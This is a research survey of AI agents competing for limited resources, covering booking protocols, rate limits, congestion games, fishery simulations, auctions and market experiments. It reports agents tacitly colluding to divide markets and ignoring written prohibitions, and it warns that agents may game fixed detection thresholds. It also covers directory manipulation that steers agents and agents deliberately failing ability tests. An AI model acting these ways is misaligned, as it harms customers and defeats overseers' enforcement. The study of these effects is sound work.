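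MCP requires servers to limit how often agents call their tools, although the *Tools* specification sets no figure. The July 2026 revision puts the tool's name where a rate limiter can read it without opening the rest of the request, so a service can easily set a stricter limit on bookings than on menu searches. Servers also indicate how long a list of tools stays current, so agents can reuse it instead of requesting it again, and can notify agents when the list changes. A booking service might notify agents of free tables in the same way. That would end most of the constant checking, but 1,000 agents receiving the same notice might all ask for the table at once.

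A badly placed rate limit can cause a service to do work without being paid. Ling and colleagues sent 50 requests in one second to an AI service that used x402 and could settle only 10 payments a second by default. The service answered all 50 requests but collected payment for only five, because the limit applied to settlement and not to requests. They recommend reserving capacity to settle the payment before starting work, so that an overloaded service turns buyers away instead of serving them for free.

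None of this limits what one user does across sites. An agent could reserve tables at ten restaurants for the same Friday and let its user choose at the last minute, while each restaurant's service receives a single normal booking. The x402 specification does not cover the buyer's budget, and an MCP server's rate limit covers only its own tools. A limit across sites would need an identifier that all the sites recognise, which well-designed personhood credentials avoid to protect privacy. A non-refundable fee would discourage extra bookings without anyone having to link them. At $5 a table, the nine unused reservations would cost the user $45.

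### Who is writing the standards

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, has become the main home for this work. Its Agentic AI Foundation looks after MCP, and that foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) presented the July revision as a way to make the protocol easier to run and extend. x402 has also moved to the Linux Foundation. OSS Korea's conference slides, *x402* (2026), date the plan to April 2026 and the operational launch to July. Shared ownership makes it less likely that one company will change a protocol to suit itself, although large companies still build much of the software that uses it.

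Work at the IETF is less settled. The two AAuth documents are Internet-Drafts, which can be revised or abandoned. A draft on payment receipts for x402, published through the IETF (2026), was set to expire on 29 November 2026, and its text says it should be cited only as work in progress.

x401 is at version 0.1.0. Help Net Security reports that Proof plans to submit it to a group on agent authentication at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. The US standards agency NIST contributes an older piece of this system, a scale of how thoroughly someone has checked a person's identity. Proof's identity service holds certification at the second level of that scale. This tells a booking service how carefully Proof checked the user, but nothing about how her agent will behave.

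### Agents that do not take part

All these protocols are voluntary, and the agents that cause the most trouble have the least reason to adopt them. An agent that signs its requests is easy to limit, charge or block, and it may avoid all three by passing for a person instead. Sites could treat unsigned requests with more suspicion, but that would also affect people, whose browsers do not send these signatures either.

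The objection applies much more strongly to protocols that label agents than to those that control access. If a booking service confirms a table only after payment, an agent that ignores x402 gets no table. But if people can still book for free on an ordinary web page, agents gain by posing as people, just as they do when a site reserves separate tables for people and agents.

A reservation service could charge everyone the same fee and refund it to diners who turn up. This would discourage unused reservations without requiring the service to tell agents from people. However, it would do little about constant checking for open tables, and some diners would dislike paying in advance.

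Even agents that follow a protocol can be misled by others that follow it too. x402 has a directory where agents can look for sellers. Li, Wang and Wang tested this kind of directory and found that a single seller with a carefully written description attracted 71.8% of the agents' choices. Five fake sellers under one attacker's control attracted 60.2%. All of these sellers could have quoted prices and accepted payment exactly as the specification requires.

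## Laboratory tests of agents sharing a limited resource

A website that sets a charge or a limit has to guess how agents will react. Laboratory experiments can replace some of this guesswork. In most experiments so far, copies of one language model play a simple game for many rounds.

### Fifty agents and two roads

Ezaki and colleagues published the most thorough of these experiments in September 2026. Every day, fifty agents commuted by one of two identical roads. The trip took 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes on a road used by *n* of the *N* commuters, so everyone took 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all used the same road.

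Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. It received the road it had taken and its travel time for each of the previous five days, along with an instruction to consider how others might react to the same information. Ezaki and colleagues tested four versions of the daily broadcast, running the 60-day game ten times with each.

| Daily broadcast | Mean travel time in the median run | What the agents did |
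|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | Many moved to yesterday's faster road, often too many |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | Split almost evenly |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers were expected to follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% used the same road |

If every agent had flipped a coin, the average would have been 60.8 minutes. All four groups did worse, two of them far worse.

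In the group that received the warning, agents on the crowded road had no good reason to stay there. With 47 agents on that road and three on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would be the fourth on the other road and would need 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues continued the ten runs to day 100, and the crowding persisted in all of them.

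Unlike in the booking contest, where constant checking was each agent's best choice, the agents here were also failing their own users. In the run whose explanations Ezaki and colleagues classified, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, but they fit the result. Each agent avoided the empty road because it expected the others to take it.

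**Warning only some of the agents** produced the shortest trips. In groups of 20, where unwarned agents received yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, 69 with ten, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. Unwarned agents picked yesterday's emptier road about 70% of the time, and warned agents picked it about 4% of the time. If 30% of the group gets the warning, the share on that road should be about 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or 50%. A service with spare capacity to announce might therefore benefit from sending agents different messages. It would first have to measure how the models respond, and repeat the measurement when developers update them.

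When travel times replaced the warning halfway through, on day 31, at least 96% of the agents chose the empty road at once, which moved the jam there. Once the group settled, trips averaged 67 to 74 minutes.

Other models reacted in the same direction but less strongly. The warning added about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither model's groups locked onto one road. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering cut the average under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But groups of GPT-6 Luna, a newer model that reasons by default, locked onto one road in all ten runs, including the five with only the harmless tip.

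Ezaki and colleagues used only one model in each group, and suggest that mixing models might reduce the crowding. Real traffic would be mixed, though perhaps with only two or three popular models.

### What people did in the same game

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people, in 12 groups of 20, and paid them more for shorter trips. Trips averaged 62 minutes whether the groups saw the travel times or the tip with the warning. That is the average expected if all 20 people in a group chose by coin flip.

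People managed this without all behaving randomly, because some usually followed the tip, others usually avoided it, and the two habits roughly cancelled out across the group. These habits persisted from the first half of the session to the second. The agents lacked this variety, and under the warning 98 of 100 followed the tip on fewer than one day in ten.

Another 240 people then shared the roads with agents, and everyone received the tip and the warning. With five agents among 20 commuters, people and agents both averaged about 61 minutes. With ten agents, people averaged 57 minutes and agents 67. With 15, people averaged 44 and agents 80. The people had found the empty road, and in the groups with 15 agents they took it 91% of the time. Yet they had little idea how many agents they were playing with. On average, they guessed 63% when the true share was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%.

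So crowding may hurt people who use agents and benefit those who choose for themselves. In restaurant booking, agent users have the advantage instead, because the fastest gets the table. But when people do better by choosing differently from the crowd, an agent that chooses like a million others puts its user at a disadvantage. The group average would hide this. Groups with 15 agents averaged 71 minutes, much better than the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but their agents still lost 20 minutes compared with an even split.

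### When copies have to take turns

The same tendency appears in much smaller games. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that two copies of a model tend to settle on the same action. This helps when both gain by matching, but hurts when the best result requires different actions. Sharing a limited resource usually does require different actions, since some agents have to wait while others go. Choosing at random would break the tie, but *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) notes that language models struggle to do so.

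*Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, from February 2026, tested agents sharing a resource with a fixed number of places. In each round, three or four agents decided separately whether to request a place. If too many did, the resource overloaded. An agent scored a point if it requested a place when there was room or held back when the resource overloaded. Otherwise, it lost a point.

The study compared the agents with a simple random rule, under which each agent makes requests just often enough to fill the places on average. With three agents and one place, each makes a request with probability 1/3:

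- Nobody makes a request with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27.
- Exactly one agent does with probability 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27.
- Two or three do in the remaining 7/27 of rounds, so the overload rate is 25.9%.

If four agents share two places and each independently makes a request half the time, they overload the resource in 5/16 of rounds, or 31.25%. This is the baseline for the study's comparison of models, which used the same setup. Larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models from the same companies.

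Part of that difference from the random rule comes from the scoring, because the agents' goal was to win points, not to avoid overload. Suppose each of the other three agents makes a request with probability *p*. A request then wins if at most one of them does the same, and holding back wins only if all three make requests. The two chances are equal when *p* is about 65%. If all four agents choose independently at that rate, none can gain by changing its own rate, and the resource overloads in about 57% of rounds. By this standard, the smaller models did roughly what self-interested players would do, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. That result is shaky because the 43 runs varied the personality instructions and the method of adding randomness as well as model size.

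Personality instructions alone greatly changed how often agents overloaded the resource. In groups of three larger-model agents sharing one place, overload occurred in 25% of rounds when the prompt described a cautious character and in 89% when it described an optimist. But caution could also leave agents without a place for long periods, which a count of overloads doesn't show. Across the whole study, agents that seldom made requests went, on average, as long as 73.5 rounds in a row without getting a place.

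Tests with three or four agents may also understate the danger of agents behaving alike. If the requests of any two of *N* agents have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of total requests is 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if the requests were independent. A correlation of 0.1 raises the variance by 30% among four agents, which a short experiment could easily miss, but multiplies it by about 101 among 1,000 agents.

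### Fisheries, and agents that write their own laws

Overfishing leaves fewer fish for later, unlike traffic congestion, which clears every night. Most tests with this kind of lasting damage derive from GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), a lake in GovSim holds up to 100 units of fish, and each agent privately decides how many to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100. If the stock falls below five, the fishery collapses. The game lasts at most 12 rounds, and the agents can talk between rounds. Other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a polluted river.

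Starting with 100 fish, five agents could catch ten each every round indefinitely, because the remaining 50 would double to 100. If each catches 12, the stock falls from 100 to 80 to 40, and in the third round there are too few fish for everyone to catch 12. GovSim found that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures occurred because the agents did not work out the long-term consequences of each catch.

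GovSim's agents could make promises but had no way to enforce them. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents write laws as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal and showed its likely effects, the agents voted, and any law that passed ran automatically in every later round. Each agent needed seven fish a round, and an agent that could not cover a shortfall from savings dropped out for good. Rehm tested eight models, running each five times in every condition.

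| Condition | Sustainable catch, against a need of 35 | Survived without laws | Survived with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight supply | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Survival here means that the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. The gain under abundance is 22.5 percentage points, or nine more runs out of 40. It is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211), so the result is encouraging but inconclusive. The difference under fatal scarcity is one run.

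Laws can stop agents from wasting fish but can't increase the supply. A catch of 28 feeds only four agents, so without savings somebody has to leave or starve. The agents proposed removing members, which Rehm does not count as starvation, but nearly always voted the proposals down. Bills whose preview named a victim made up 16.9% of all proposals, and 1.6% of those bills passed. Catch limits, which are the fishery's version of rate limits, passed 35.4% of the time. Starting the group with 100 units in a shared treasury raised survival under fatal scarcity to 27.5%, as did letting the agents reason at greater length.

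The way a ballot presented a law affected agents' votes more than the law's content did. Rehm changed only the timing of a removal law. It won 8% of votes when the preview showed a named agent leaving at once, and 55% when the removal would come in a later round and the preview showed nothing. Most voters in the second case described the removal in their own words, so they had not overlooked it. In another test, under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time when given a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when given one about self-interest.

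If a platform let its users' agents vote on rate limits, whoever wrote the summaries would have a great deal of power over the result. The platform would also have to supply the enforcement that was built into Rehm's software, which prevented agents in the simulated lake from fishing under a second name.

### Could the agents have done better?

The depletion of a shared resource is weak evidence that agents behaved badly if they could not have prevented it. *Draining the Energy Commons* therefore calculates what was possible and compares it with what the agents did.

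Four copies of one model each managed a household's electricity for 24 rounds. Each copy could store energy, add to or draw from a shared reserve, or switch off part of its household's demand. After using their own supplies, the four households together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a round from the reserve. The reserve refilled fastest when half full, and the researchers set this peak rate at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round.

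GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve at the first two rates and overused it at the last two. At the lowest rate, total requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace. That is roughly the full 11 kWh, so overall the agents seem to have cut back very little. The reserve fell below half full within five to seven rounds. It then refilled more slowly, and the agents' own supply suffered.

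The researchers then calculated two alternatives under the same physical rules. In one, a planner chose a single policy for the good of all four households, while in the other, each household looked after only itself. If a benefit one round later counts for 95% as much as a benefit now, the reserve stays healthy in both cases. At 90%, the selfish households run it down about as badly as the real agents did.

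Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the result, since a selfish but patient household would have used less electricity. The agents acted as though they cared little about their own later rounds, even though they were instructed to keep their electricity running for as long as the simulation lasted. This behavior does not establish what went on inside the models. The agents also had no record of one another's past use and could not communicate, whereas the calculation used the exact refill formula. A clearer forecast might have helped.

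Patience would help less on a public website, where each agent bears a far smaller share of the damage than each of these four households did.

### Experiments with prices

In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) compared ways of selling scarce computing services to up to 90 simulated buyers with deadlines. In their market, software raised the prices of crowded services until demand roughly matched capacity. The alternatives included a fixed posted price, a posted price that moved with demand, and a priority ranking like the one in Kubernetes, a popular system for managing groups of servers. They scored each method by the value of the work it completed, as a share of a benchmark calculated in hindsight.

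At high load, the posted price that moved with demand scored 91% to 97% and the market scored 90% to 98%, with the posted price ahead in four of six settings. A fixed price tuned for that load did about as well as the market, but one tuned for the wrong load fell behind in every setting where the two fixed prices differed. The priority ranking trailed the market in all six settings, by 1.5 to 10 percentage points. At medium load, the market beat both kinds of posted price, though its lead over the fixed ones was at most about three points.

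Another weakness of the market was that it relied on buyers to report what their tasks were worth, and a buyer could gain by exaggerating, most often by 10% to 30%. When Lovén and colleagues cut capacity to a tenth, exaggerating benefited buyers in as many as 94% of runs. Posted prices avoid this problem because agents only decide whether to buy and don't report a value. This is fairly good news for a booking site, because a price that follows demand is much simpler to run than an auction.

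The buyers in these tests were ordinary programs that responded to prices as their designers specified. Language-model agents contributed only recordings of their work, which were used as sample workloads. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the pricing rules, but not about whether a real agent would respond to them sensibly.

In *Congestion-Based Slot Pricing in a Railway Auction Game* (Roungas and Meijer, 2026), experts from Trafikverket, the Swedish agency that manages the railways, played a small, a medium and a large train company requesting slots on a busy line. The price of every slot rose with the total number requested. The company that requested the most slots paid 20% extra, and the one that requested the fewest got 20% off.

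Prices rose as intended, and the small company often asked for few slots and received its discount. The large company often kept asking for many slots despite the penalty, sometimes after rounds with little or no profit. Its player said afterwards that he would accept a small loss to remain the market leader and keep competitors out of the good slots.

An early spreadsheet version of the game, without the penalty, shows the motive clearly. The first slot cost 15,000 kronor, and each further request raised the price of all slots by 5%. With nine requests, four of them from the large company, every slot cost about 22,160 kronor. A fifth request from the large company would have added about 27,700 kronor to its own bill and 5,540 to its competitors' combined bill. Congestion charges are designed for buyers who are indifferent to the costs they impose on others, but a buyer who wants competitors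 to pay more sees those costs as a benefit.

Roungas and Meijer call their two sessions exploratory. They had no comparison group without the penalty, so the size of its effect is unknown. Most personal agents have no rivals to drive out, but an agent working for a ticket reseller or a large retailer might.

### The missing toll experiment

No published experiment appears to have charged language-model agents a toll that rises with congestion, although this is the remedy economists recommend most often. Several come close:

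- Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, used a language model to stand in for groups of human commuters choosing between toll roads and a free one. The tolls did not respond to traffic.
- Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *AI-Farol*, simulated a bar that changes its prices as it learns how many customers to expect. The customers were simple learning algorithms.
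- *LLM Economist* (2025) had language-model workers choose how much to work while a language-model planner adjusted their tax rates. Nobody in that simulation was crowding anybody else.

Two of these studies point to problems that could arise in real use. When Sun and Li added a second toll road that was plainly worse than the first, more of the simulated commuters chose the first. Shoppers behave the same way, so a model's response to a charge may depend on the other options available. Polenakis and colleagues describe how a venue and its customers can get stuck in a cycle if both adapt quickly. A price cut brings a crowd, the crowding disappoints people, attendance falls, and the venue cuts its price again.

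The result is hard to predict, judging from the two-road game. At the 47-to-3 split, each driver on the crowded road adds 1.6 minutes to the trips of 47 drivers, so the correct toll there is worth about 75 minutes of travel time, compared with about five on the emptier road. The toll would therefore add a 70-minute penalty to a choice that already wasted 69 minutes, a delay the agents had ignored. They might ignore the toll as well, or all respond to it on the same morning and jam the other road. But they would know a toll posted in advance, whereas they had to guess the delay from what they expected the others to do. If bad guesses about other drivers were the main problem, a posted toll could work much better than the delay did.

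## Laboratory tests of market rules for agents

Agents that buy and sell need rules about who sees which offers, when a sale closes and what sellers may not do together. Researchers have tested several such rules on language-model agents, but they apparently have not yet tested congestion tolls this way.

### A market with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which every customer and business had its own agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in some tests and contractors in others. A customer's agent could search a directory, exchange messages with businesses, receive order proposals and pay for one. The directory showed only names and descriptions, so the agent had to ask about prices and extras such as live music.

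A purchase had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements. Suppose a customer wants flautas and live music, and a plate of flautas costs $11 on average. The simulation valued a suitable meal at twice the average price, or $22, so a customer who paid $10 for it gained $12. A customer who paid $10 for the same plate at a restaurant without live music lost $10.

When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. Agents did worse when they had to write their own queries and browse pages of ten results. Even then, the leading companies' models did better than a rule of buying the cheapest matching meal without checking the extras.

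When the list of results grew from three businesses to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, even though a careful shopper could have ignored the extra 97. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that some models picked worse ones from a longer list. A platform could show agents fewer results, but whoever ranks the results would then largely decide which businesses get customers.

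### When the first offer wins

Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested favoured the first proposal it received. First proposals won between 60% and 100% of orders, while third proposals often won almost none. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, with the first proposal winning 60% of the time and the third 13%.

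A bias this strong rewards speed more than low prices or quality. Suppose three restaurants each sell the same meal for $12 and spend $8 making it. Customers' agents take the first proposal 80% of the time and the third 5%, whatever the price. The restaurant that answers third earns an average of 20 cents per customer. If it cuts its price to $10 and still answers third, it earns 10 cents. If it keeps its price at $12 and answers first, it earns $3.20. It will therefore buy faster software, and so will its competitors, but one of the three will still answer third.

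The 10- to 30-fold figure may overstate the harm to customers. Bansal and colleagues used identical businesses to test whether position in the search results mattered. If the competing proposals were equally good too, an agent that took the first one lost nothing. Taking the first proposal hurts customers when a better one arrives later. Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that this partly explains the losses from longer lists.

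A platform could hold all proposals for, for example, 30 seconds and then show them together, much as a batch auction on an exchange does with orders. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) uses a similar rule in a test of selling agents. Four merchants bid at the same time without seeing each other's offers, and a simulated customer always chooses the offer worth most to it. The test therefore does not show whether the rule would correct a buyer's bias.

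Shuffling the three restaurants' proposals might not make them compete on price. If the agent still favours whichever proposal is at the top, each restaurant wins a third of the orders regardless of its price or how quickly it submits its proposal. Listing suitable offers from lowest to highest total price would make the bias work in the customer's favour, but the platform would need to know what the customer requires, and restaurants would have a reason to move costs into fees that the total leaves out.

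How much this matters depends on how strongly an option's position in a list affects agents' choices. In Microsoft's tests, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about equally among three positions in the search results. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October audit of AI shoppers, reports that they strongly favour whatever comes first (primacy bias). *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats order effects as something testers must rule out before they can tell what a model prefers. Nobody seems to have rerun Microsoft's market with the newest models, so the current size of the first-proposal bias is unknown.

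### Firms that divide a market without agreeing to

Sellers' agents can damage a market by not competing. Economists often study this with a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put two language-model agents in charge of two firms that each made products A and B, in a market based on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues. One firm could make A for $40 and B for $50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse.

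In the 2024 version, a product's price is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it the two firms make. If the firms compete, they reach a Nash equilibrium in which each makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 a round.

Suppose each firm makes 60 units of its cheaper product and leaves the other product to its rival. The price rises to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. A firm that also made 20 units of its rival's product would earn $2,000 in that round. But if the rival responded by competing again, the firm would earn $356 less in every later round than if both had kept to their own products. An agent that looks a few rounds ahead therefore has a reason not to make its rival's product, even though nobody has proposed a deal.

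The agents could not send each other messages. Each received the history of quantities, prices and profits, kept notes on its plans, and was told to maximise its firm's long-run profit and to try many strategies before settling on one. Under these conditions, many pairs divided the market. In a similar result from 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simpler learning programs can settle on high prices without communicating.

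Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, every prompt contained a notice that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. The third had enforced rules with penalties. A collusion tier from 0 to 4 measured how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than in the competitive equilibrium.

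| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean collusion tier** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with severe collusion (tier 4)** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Mean tier, two GPT-5 Mini agents** | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| **Mean tier, two Grok-4 Fast agents** | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

The enforced rules lowered the mean tier for all six combinations of models. The prohibition seems to have helped with Grok-4 Fast and backfired with GPT-5 Mini, so on average it had almost no effect.

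### How the enforcement worked

The enforcement system had four parts:

1. **Published rules.** Before the firms made any decisions, the system issued a file listing every status a firm could have, what would move it from one status to another, and the penalties. The software could take only the actions in this file.
2. **Detection.** A program checked the market's public data for firms changing output in step, firms keeping their output unusually close together, one firm dominating a product, and firms specialising. It used fixed thresholds and no language model.
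3. **Sanctions.** A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. The last resort was suspension from the market for several rounds. Firms that changed course could earn credits that reduced their fines.
4. **A log.** The system recorded every case and penalty in a file that it could add to but not rewrite, along with a digital fingerprint of the rules in force.

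Each round, every firm also received a notice of its own status, its rival's status and how to recover.

Enforcement deters collusion if the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is at least as large as the gain. In the worked example, each firm gains $356 a round by dividing the market. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, so it deters the firm only if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. If the fine takes the whole profit, a 20% chance is enough.

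The agents read the rules but did not always obey them. Across the 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one sanction in 81 runs. A real marketplace that issued sanctions on that scale would also have to handle mistaken fines and appeals, which the simulation did not.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the fines. Every round, the notices repeated the advice to "diversify across commodities", which is more specific than anything in the written prohibition. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the fines from that of the advice.

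Instructions alone worked better in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), where agents set prices instead of quantities and a simple instruction to avoid collusion changed their behaviour. Results differed greatly between models. When both agents valued future profits, prices rose by 57% with a recent commercial model and by 22% with the older DeepSeek-R1. Pairing a large model with a smaller one could even reinforce collusion, because one led and the other followed. A written prohibition is easy to add and worth including, but a platform cannot rely on it.

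### What the collusion study leaves open

The 2026 tier scale measures how firms split the market, not what customers pay. In the 2024 experiment, agents often settled on each making about 80 units of one product and five of the other, which the scale counts as severe collusion. But together the firms then make 85 units of each product, more than competing firms would, so customers pay $57.50 per unit instead of $63.33.

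Profits suggest that something similar happened in 2026. Without rules, the two firms together earned an average of $79,829 per run. Competing firms would earn that much in about 28 rounds, but the original experiment lasted 50. So the study is good evidence that sanctions can stop agents from doing what a rule forbids, but much weaker evidence that customers gained.

The detector also looked for preset patterns, mainly the ones that the tier scale measured. Firms can raise prices in other ways. Suppose each makes 35 units of its cheaper product and 25 of the other. The price is $70, as high as under a complete division, and each firm earns $1,550, $106 more than by competing. Yet both firms specialise less than competitors would, so the run would be in tier 0. The check for firms keeping their output close together might catch them, depending on its threshold. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues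 warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

A market with two firms is unusually easy to police. Everyone can see which firm caused a change in output, and the researchers knew both firms' costs, which they needed to calculate the competitive benchmark. The operator of a website with thousands of sellers knows neither who caused a change in output nor what the sellers' costs are. But collusion should be harder to sustain among many sellers, because any one of them can undercut the rest.

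The simulated firms also could not leave or change identity. On a real platform, a seller facing a fine of 100% could return under a new name or move to a platform with no such rules, so sanctions like these depend on the identity systems and deposits described earlier.

### Users with weaker agents

A market without collusion can still favour users who have better agents. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings without consulting them. In the version where people really exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two other versions, Anthropic randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

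For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent representing the same seller sold it to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

The users did not seem to notice a difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on average. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in three. All the users were volunteers from one company, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

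*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two remedies that others have suggested for such gaps between agents. One is a baseline service that gives everyone at least a decent agent. This would narrow the gap but not close it, since wealthier users could still buy a better one. The other is a credential that lets agents deal only with agents of similar ability. That would be hard to enforce, because a strong agent can deliberately fail a test to trade with weak ones. It would also leave users of weak agents with fewer trading partners.

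It may be easier to change how the market sets prices. Four rules could help:

- **Price histories.** A marketplace could show users what similar items sold for, so that the owner of the $38 bike would at least learn about the $65 one.
- **Fixed prices.** If a seller has to offer everyone the same price, a buyer's weak agent cannot pay more than a strong one for the same item. The seller's agent still has to choose the price well.
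- **Approval of large deals.** Asking the user before an expensive sale would limit the damage, but only if the user knows what a good price is.
- **Auctions.** When several buyers want an item, their bids can set the price without any haggling.

In one of Anthropic's examples, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. If the same buyers had bid against each other in an auction, the seller's bargaining skill would probably have mattered much less. An auction would not help with only one interested buyer.

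### Do agents bid truthfully?

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This is the simplest case of the VCG payments described earlier, so an agent does best to bid what the item is worth to its user. A weak agent that follows this rule does as well as the strongest possible agent. Suppose an item is worth $30 to an agent's user and the highest rival bid is $25. An agent that bids $30 wins and pays $25. If it bids $20 to save money, it loses an item that would have left its user $5 better off.

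In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether language models bid as auction theory predicts. Three agents bid for an item worth between $0 and $49 to each of them. In one version, they submitted sealed bids. In the other, the price rose in steps of 50 cents, and each agent decided at every step whether to stay in. The last agent left paid the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. In theory, both versions give the same winner and almost the same price.

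| Model | Average error, sealed bids | Average error, rising price |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| **GPT-4o** | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

With sealed bids, all four models bid too little on average, whereas people in similar experiments tend to bid too much. The models' written plans suggest why. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit, which makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but in this auction they did not. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of the item's value whether the winner paid the first-, second- or third-highest bid. The rising-price auction largely corrected the problem, because an agent only has to stay in while the price is below the item's value.

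Zhu and colleagues also tested four newer models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their sealed bids missed the true value by an average of only 3 cents, but this accuracy depended on the wording of the instructions. When the instructions described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, without mentioning the second-highest bid, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly worked out the best bid for a different auction, in which winners pay what they bid. The best bid there, with three bidders, is two-thirds of the item's value. The two GPT-5 models did not make this mistake.

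Smaller models also differ under identical rules. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), one Llama model's winning bid equalled its true value in all 30 runs, while another's did so in only one. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most every time. Small errors like these do not change the winner unless two bidders value the item almost equally, but they can change the price. If three copies of one model all bid 85% of their values, the bidder with the highest value still wins, but the seller receives 15% less.

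A better explanation of the rules can help older models. Zhu and colleagues added a short statement that a bid determines whether the agent wins, not what it pays. The average size of the four older models' errors fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens after winning and after losing reduced it to $1.29. Asking the agents to think about their rivals' bids made their bidding worse. Telling them to be averse to risk, as a cautious user might well do, also made it worse.

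None of the 600 plans written after that statement repeated its reasoning, although the bids had improved. An auction site should therefore test its instructions by checking agents' bids rather than their explanations.

Simple explanations also helped in a system that uses no money. Some cities assign school places by student-proposing deferred acceptance, in which students rank the schools and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority. Rejected students move on to their next choice, and the process repeats until no school rejects anyone. Students cannot gain by misstating their preferences, but the four older models still put an average of 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. This fell to 0.2% after a brief explanation that rejection only sends an applicant to the next choice. A booking site could assign restaurant tables the same way, with a lottery to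 set priorities. An agent would submit one ranking before the deadline and gain nothing by asking again.

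## What happened when a live network of agents changed its rules

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post in topic communities, comment and vote. People, at least officially, can only watch. Moltbook's agents belonged to thousands of strangers with their own aims, unlike the agents in the laboratory tests, which followed prompts that researchers wrote. The site's rules changed six times in its first five weeks, giving researchers a rare chance to see how a rate limit affects a real population of agents.

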